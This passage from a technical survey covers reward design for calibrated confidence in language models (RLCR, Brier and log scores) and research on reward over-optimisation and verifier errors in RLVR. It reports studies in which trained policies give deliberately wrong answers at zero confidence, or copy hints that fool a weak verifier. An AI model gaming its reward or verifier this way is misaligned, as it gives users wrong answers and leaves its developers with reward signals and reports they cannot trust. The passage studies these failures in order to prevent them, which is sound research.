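where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%. Neither repair needs to know the correct answer. PPO-M treats the responses people preferred as the good ones, and PPO-C treats any above-average score as good.

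The table averages the published results over six tests, for answers the models gave without written reasoning. For the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating, as in PPO-M and PPO-C, but training used the ordinary reward model.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, calibration error | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, calibration error | Mistral 7B, accuracy |
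|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.43 | 51% | 0.40 | 55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54% | 0.40 | 56% |
| Ordinary PPO with confidence prompts | 0.46 | 54% | 0.41 | 55% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54% | 0.33 | 56% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 54% | 0.35 | 55% |

These results are more mixed than Leng and colleagues' description of ordinary PPO as worsening calibration. PPO without confidence prompts improved Llama's calibration on four of the six tests and worsened Mistral's on five, mostly by small amounts. The harm is clearer in the third row, where calibration was worse than the supervised model's on five tests for both Llama and Mistral. This fits the diagnosis, since the reward model's preference for high ratings can directly affect training only if the policy writes ratings for it to score.

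Both repairs reduced the error with little loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of conversational ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the confidence ratings hardly improved at separating right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative ratings score 0.5. For Llama, AUROC averaged 0.55 before reinforcement learning, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C. The repaired models had probably learned to state lower confidence in general, rather than specifically on the questions they got wrong.

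Another flaw of PPO-C is that its reward never favours an intermediate confidence such as 70%. For a given answer, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is always highest at one end of the range. If the answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the best confidence to state is 100%, and if it is slightly below, 0%.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Forecasters have used such rules for decades, including the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

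Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, and the policy states a confidence of *q*. One simple penalty is the distance between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 − *q* for a correct answer and *q* for a wrong one. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

which is again a straight line in *q*. If *p* is 0.7, the penalty is smallest at *q* = 1, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

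Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, and the expected penalty becomes

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The second is the penalty an honest forecaster still receives because the outcome is uncertain.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It is log *q* for a correct answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), and its slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = *p*. These are the expected penalties when *p* is 0.7, with the log score's sign reversed so that lower is better in every column:

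| Stated confidence | Distance | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log penalty is infinite for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. This difference matters in practice when a trainer combines the score with a reward for correctness.

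### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward of 1 or 0. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*². The expected reward is therefore

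p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If Paris has a 60% chance of being right and New York 30%, answering "Paris, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.36 and answering "New York, 30%" has 0.09. Claiming 100% for Paris lowers its expected reward to 0.20.

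Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. The policy wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer was, and then its confidence in the answer. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which supplies passages with each question. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed none, one or both of the two passages needed for the answer, each for a third of the questions. The verifier required an exact match with the stored answer.

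They compared RLCR with a model trained only on correctness, which stated its confidence only when prompted during testing. They also paired that model with a classifier, a separate copy of Qwen trained to predict from the question and the written solution whether the answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
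|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row looks like a model that claims 100% confidence every time. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50, and its Brier score and calibration error would both equal its error rate, which was 37%. On the other tests, its calibration error also matched its error rate, 46%. RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA, and its stated confidence was somewhat informative. If it had stated its average accuracy on every question, its Brier score would have been about 0.235, compared with the 0.21 it achieved. RLCR was therefore better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the improvement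 was much smaller than the drop in calibration error suggests.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. A developer who needs short responses can therefore omit the analysis and keep much of the improvement.

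When the model answers a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence is also more accurate than a plain majority vote. The method works less well on unfamiliar material. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and when the model gave several incompatible answers to a question outside its training distribution, the confidences often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR trains the policy to predict the verifier's verdict. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, and the verifier accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *g* of correct ones, the policy earns the most reward on average by stating a confidence of *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. For example, if the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, the policy should state 60% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct. An exact-match verifier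 pushes stated confidence down instead, because it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. A calibration test that uses the same verifier will not detect either error.

### How a small change breaks the reward

RLCR's two terms pull in different directions on hard questions. A policy can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, and only the reward for correctness stops this from paying. Now suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the weight of the Brier term:

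R = y − 2(q − y)²

Honest confidence still maximises the expected reward for any given answer, but that reward is now *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1). When the policy's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, this is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The policy therefore gets more expected reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose whenever its best answer is less than 50% likely to be correct.

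A log score of the same weight as the correctness reward is worse still. These are the expected rewards for an honest attempt, and any negative figure is worse than a deliberate mistake:

| Chance that the best answer is correct | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Doubled Brier term | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

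Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and in July 2026 they set out three conditions that rule it out:

- The reward for a correct answer rises with the stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
- For any chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that chance.
- When confidence is honest, the expected reward rises with the chance of being correct.

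The doubled Brier term meets the first two conditions and fails the third. There is a quick way to check for this. Write f(*c*) for the reward of a correct answer at confidence *c*, and g(*c*) for the reward of a wrong one. An honest answer has an expected reward of *p*f(*p*) + (1 − *p*)g(*p*). Differentiating gives

f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

and the bracket is zero, because the second condition makes *c* = *p* the peak. The third condition therefore requires correct answers to earn more than wrong ones at every confidence. By the first condition the gap between them is narrowest at zero, so a developer only has to compare the two rewards there. Under RLCR, a correct answer and a wrong one both earn 0 at zero confidence, so the reward just passes. With the doubled term, the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. With the log score, the correct answer earns minus infinity.

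This check also explains why Damani and colleagues require a bounded scoring rule. A trainer can still use the log score by giving it less weight and keeping confidences away from 0% and 100%.

RLCR's reward is a weighted sum of scores on the exams that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and abstaining scores 0. Suppose there is an exam for every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, and a policy that states confidence *q* answers in those with thresholds below *q* and abstains in the rest. If each exam has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the weighted scores add up to 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, as in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting a slightly weaker version of their conditions is a sum of this kind, apart from a constant for each outcome.

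To find out whether policies actually exploit the flaw, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with several rewards, using Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation that can itself cause overconfidence. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, so that some questions lacked the evidence they needed. These are the accuracies:

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
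|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The drop was larger on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic, because the model more often has less than a 50% chance of answering them correctly. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it stopped giving correct answers, even on the easy problems.

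The doubled term had almost no effect on BigMath, although the policy answered fewer than a third of the hard questions correctly, so a developer who tested it only there would have seen no problem. Accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA also barely changed. An incentive to answer wrongly doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to exploit it, and Tan and colleagues don't establish what determines whether it does.

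It is debatable how bad the exploit is when the model answers "Unknown, 0%". This is effectively an abstention, and the doubled Brier term sets the same break-even point of one half that TruthRL sets explicitly. But the developer hasn't chosen that threshold and may not know it exists. The reward is also the same for "Unknown, 0%" as for an invented birthplace followed by "0%", which a reader could easily quote without the number.

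Meeting the conditions removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but it doesn't guarantee good training. One reward that meets all three gives *c* for a correct answer and *c* + log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Training with it reached only 29.2% on the hard DeepMath problems, compared with 41.9% for training on correctness alone. Since this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, the cause may be poor optimisation. RLCR penalises a confidence that is 10 points too high as much as one that is 10 points too low, but other rewards that meet the conditions penalise one error more than the other. Models trained on those rewards generally became more overconfident or more cautious as a result. A reward that penalises overconfidence more heavily could be useful to a developer who considers it the more harmful mistake.

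### Training with PPO on the log score

Both RLCR and the experiments by Tan and colleagues used algorithms related to PPO. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used PPO itself, with a clipped log score. The policy answers a question and states its confidence, *q*. A correct answer scores log *q* and a wrong one scores log(1 − *q*). Clipping keeps *q* away from 0 and 1 so that no answer receives an infinite penalty. With limits of 1% and 99%, for example, the worst score is log 0.01, or about −4.6.

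The reward has no separate term for correctness. Damani and colleagues describe the method as effective at calibration, but note that optimising calibration alone can reduce accuracy, particularly in larger models, which may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. With the limits above, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.67, while a deliberate mistake at 1% confidence scores −0.01. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer and state its confidence using only an unclipped log score, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four of their datasets. This shows what the incentive can do, but the experiment used a different algorithm and model, so it doesn't show what happened in *Rewarding Doubt*. The incentive disappears if the answer is fixed before the policy chooses its confidence, because the policy can then improve its score only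 by stating a more accurate confidence.

Band and colleagues also used PPO and a log score, but they scored the forecasts a reader makes from the model's text. They designed their method for paragraphs, where a single confidence at the end would give little information about any one claim. They call a text linguistically calibrated if it enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts. For example, if a doctor reads a model-written case note and concludes that condition A is 80% likely, condition A should be the right diagnosis in about 80% of such cases.

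In the first of two training stages, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a stronger model summarises them into one, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples name one band and 5% another, the summary gives the first with high confidence and mentions the second as a possibility. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on these summaries teaches it to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Goldberg also proposed starting with imitation, to teach models to say "I don't know".

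In the second stage, each training example pairs a request for a paragraph with a related trivia question that the policy doesn't see. After the policy writes its paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the question. The reader consists of two fine-tuned language models, one that extracts possible answers from the paragraph and one that assigns a probability to each. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the true answer.

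This reward gives the policy no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. Suppose the question is where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A paragraph that leads the reader to put 60% on Paris scores log 0.6, or −0.51. One that names only New York and adds that this is almost certainly wrong scores very low, because the reader still puts very little probability on Paris. *Rewarding Doubt* applies the log score to whether the policy's own answer is correct, which the policy can make predictable by choosing a bad answer. Here the log score applies to the true answer, so the policy has to provide information about it, and the same score rewards both knowledge and calibration.

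The simulated reader's probabilities don't automatically add up to 100%, so a paragraph might lead it to assign 90% to each of three incompatible answers. Band and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the total differs from 100%, and they use a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reader.

The baseline was a second version of Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO on the same questions to include the correct answer in its paragraph, with no reward for calibration. On trivia questions, the method that scored the reader's forecasts produced much better-calibrated forecasts and equal or better accuracy. This held for human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew, and for simulated ones. With simulated readers, it also held on science and biomedical questions unlike the training data. Calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although the smaller model knew far less.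 The PPO stage improved both accuracy and calibration over the first stage alone.

Band and colleagues also tested biographies of 500 people, checking each claim with a version of FActScore. The model had never trained on biographies, but it attached separate confidences to claims throughout the text. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence to the claim that he had been chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus. Both stages of the method produced more accurate biographies than the PPO model with the correctness reward. The researchers were surprised that even the first stage did so, and attribute this to a higher proportion of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Vaguer writing also accounted for some of the gain in accuracy in the summaries that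 Roit and colleagues studied.

### Training confidence separately

A trainer can apply RLCR's idea to a long answer by having the policy state its confidence after every sentence and averaging the scores. Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 method of this kind that uses a log score. But the calibration score then depends more on the answer's accuracy than on whether its confidences are right.

Suppose the policy writes two ten-sentence answers and states 80% confidence in every sentence. Nine sentences are true in the first answer and six in the second. The table gives the average Brier score at 80% confidence, and the score if the policy had instead matched the share of true sentences by stating 90% in the first answer and 60% in the second.

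| True sentences | Brier score at 80% | Brier score at honest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Correcting the confidence improves the scores by 0.01 and 0.04, but the two answers differ by 0.18 as written. When GRPO compares them, the first gets a much higher advantage, and nearly all of the difference comes from its accuracy. Every token in the answer shares this advantage, so the trainer has in effect added a second reward for correctness and only a weak signal about confidence. This happens because the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and the second term, which the stated confidence cannot affect, is usually larger.

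One way to avoid this is to apply the correctness reward only to the answer tokens and the calibration score only to the confidence tokens. The answer, and therefore *p*(1 − *p*), is already fixed when the policy writes its confidence, so the policy can improve its calibration score only by reducing (*q* − *p*)². The calibration score also no longer rewards the policy for deliberately writing a wrong answer. The separation is incomplete because the same network produces both kinds of token.

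In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026), Ma and colleagues argue for separating the two objectives. Tan and colleagues describe the paper's confidence reward as minus the distance between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. They object that this is not a proper scoring rule, so stating honest confidence may not maximise the reward. The objection is correct in general, but how much it matters depends on the smoothing. The reward favours extreme confidence when accuracy is measured by a single outcome of 0 or 1, as shown above. If the measure is instead an accurate estimate of the policy's success rate, the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that rate. The reward should therefore work about as well as the estimate does.

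Another option is to correct the model's confidence after reinforcement learning. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated confidence because it fits the probabilities of the training data, whereas PPO, GRPO and DPO produce overconfidence by exploiting the reward. It proposes following reinforcement learning with another round of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The paper also tested retrieving documents only when confidence was low, which on TriviaQA gave 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals.

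The classifier that Damani and colleagues tested is the most complete form of separation, since a second network estimates the confidence and the policy trains on correctness alone. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and did somewhat worse on unfamiliar tests. For models that trained on mathematics, the comparison looks different:

| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, five other tests | AUROC, five other tests | Calibration error, five other tests |
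|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after supervised fine-tuning | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On mathematics, the classifier was much better than RLCR at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, although their calibration errors were equal. RLCR matched it only after brief supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. With this fine-tuning, accuracy on the other tests was about seven points lower, which Damani and colleagues think may be due to forgetting. Outside mathematics, the classifier's confidence was little better than chance at identifying correct answers, while both versions of RLCR did better.

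Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because the policy reasons about its uncertainty, because its confidence has to adjust as its ability changes during training, or because one network can use the same internal information to answer and to judge its confidence. They tested only the first explanation. Removing the written analysis did raise RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar tests from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the classifier's 0.24. For a narrow task with plenty of checked answers, a separate classifier is a reasonable choice if the developer can run a second model. For a general assistant, the evidence so far favours training correctness and confidence together, but it comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and mostly from short answers.

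## How over-optimisation sets in

Early in training, rewarding the verifier's mistakes usually does little harm, because most of the gain in score comes from real improvement. Over-optimisation begins when the remaining gains come mainly from those mistakes. To find that point, a trainer has to measure the gold reward throughout training, which is very expensive if people judge the answers.

### A law for the rise and fall of the gold reward

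*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a model in place of the human judges. The gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it marked the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold standard was a model, they could score the policy with it as often as they liked.

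They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. R is the gain over the initial policy's average score. The constant α sets how much the policy gains as it starts to move, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-n sampling, the law is R(d) = d(α − βd).

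The slope of the first curve is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain reaches zero at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
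| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak. At a KL divergence of 50, which is 2.5 times the value at the peak, the policy still has 86% of its maximum gain. The gain reaches zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since they settled on it using values of n up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

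Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by two ways in which a proxy can go wrong. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, choosing high-scoring responses selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If the two vary equally, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy reward. Noise of this kind can therefore reduce α, but it doesn't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any that the proxy was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the proxy may give a high score to an answer that is far too long.

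### What moved the peak, and what the KL penalty did

A larger reward model delayed the peak. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell steadily. Small changes in β have large effects. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

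More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it was better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. This is weak evidence that larger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model, since it comes from only two policy sizes.

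The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point and made the gold reward level off earlier. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward, so the gap between them was wider. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

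They also calculated the effect of pausing training several times to collect new labels and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same in each of k rounds, and the distances add up, the gold reward at distance d rises by βd log k. In the worked example, using two rounds instead of one would double the largest gain and move the peak to a KL divergence of about 80. They did not test this prediction, and expect it to fail if the rounds are too short.

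The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its training data. That gold-standard model was trained to represent human preferences, so a false answer counted as good if the model scored it highly. When people supply the labels, there is also a gap between what they prefer and what is true.

### The same shape without a reward model, and the role of data

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then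 fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

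The amount of preference data limits how much a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, where the gold scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the trainer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy cannot increase the maximum gain. The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is close to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL limit and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

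Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so these results don't settle the exact form, although the results for the larger proxies favoured the square root of log M. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their theory also gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

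### Does the law apply to a pass-or-fail verifier?

A reward model can always give some response a higher score, but a verifier that outputs 1 or 0 gives every accepted answer the maximum reward. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that 40% of the starting model's answers to a question are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 55% are rejected.

Under the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(r/b), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and b is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor.

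| Penalty strength b | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 1/9 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 9.5% | 14.2% | 1/9 |
| 0.2 | 88.2% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 1/9 |
| Close to 0 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 1/9 |

Weakening the penalty raises accuracy from 40% towards 89%. Accuracy never falls, unlike Gao's curve, which peaks and then declines. Accepted errors become more common, but they always make up one ninth of the accepted answers. As the penalty approaches zero, the KL divergence from the starting model rises only to log(1/0.45), or about 0.8.

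Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known result as a baseline and describe training as a filter that raises the total probability of accepted answers without changing their relative proportions. This holds for each question separately, but the share of errors among accepted answers across many questions can still change. Suppose a second question starts with 1% correct answers and 9% accepted errors. Before training, errors make up 14 of every 55 accepted answers across the two questions, or 25%. If training drives acceptance to 100% on both, they make up 51%, although the proportions within each question haven't changed. A developer who sees only the combined figure could mistake this increase for a policy learning to exploit the verifier.

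### What makes accepted errors grow

Real training differs from the filter because it takes gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Even on a single question, these steps favour whichever accepted answer is already more probable. In the example above, that is the correct answer if the 40% and the 5% each belong to a single answer. But on a question where an accepted wrong answer starts out more probable than the correct one, the steps favour the wrong answer.

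Training on one question also affects the others because they share the network's parameters. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of all 100 possible answers at every step. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its false acceptance rate was fixed. The experiment varied only how many problems shared the same accepted error. Before training, the network was right 44% of the time, and errors made up about 13% of its accepted answers, averaged over problems.

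When each problem had its own accepted error, training reduced the share of answers giving that error to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same error, the share ended at 16% and accuracy at 84%. That 16% is an average of runs ranging from 2% to 56%, so the small rise could be chance. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own error and rose by 66 when all problems had the same one. The share began to rise once a little over a quarter of the problems accepted the same error.

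Training makes a wrong answer more likely on every problem each time it is accepted on one, and less likely each time it is rejected, because a rejected answer scores below the policy's average. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

On factual questions, a faulty answer key that lists "New York" as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace would be an isolated error, since "New York" would be marked wrong on most other questions. But a phrase that fools the judge on any question would be rewarded on all of them. Some verifier repairs therefore help more than others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed the error common to all problems, and the other removed scattered errors. Removing the common error gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing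 the scattered ones at the normal learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one. They planted the errors themselves and regard the extension to real language models as a hypothesis.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for when errors take over. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions of parameter change that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. For a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the share q grows when

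(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so the share of errors can grow faster as it gets larger.

In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were errors at the start of training. When that share was 10%, accuracy rose throughout training. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The one-ninth example is close to the 10% case, but the threshold could differ for another task.

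Moya and colleagues also produced a severe failure in a language model. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The examples used for supervised fine-tuning were 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made cheating unusually easy, and the fine-tuning examples had already taught the model to cheat, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about ordinary factual training.

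More generally, the training record cannot reveal such a failure. Suppose a verifier accepts both "Paris" and "New York" as answers to a question. The sampled answers, rewards and gradients are the same whether both answers are right or only one is. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using this record alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and that no adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce them without also losing correct answers.

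Their remedy is to check some accepted answers independently. Training then makes the errors found in these audits less likely, after removing any part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because that rate stays steady, the probability lost by errors goes to correct answers. In the digit task, this raised accuracy on test prompts to 97.2% when auditors checked every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

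A graded reward can cause trouble even without shared parameters, because it can rank a worse answer above a better one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studied this on a task where a program could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. The true reward combined precision (whether the cited features mattered) and recall (whether the model cited enough of them). This scoring method resembles scoring a biography by its claims, though the task doesn't test factual knowledge.

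The researchers trained the model against the exact reward and against seven kinds of flawed verifier. The model started with a true reward of 0.73. Two figures in the table are from two separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |
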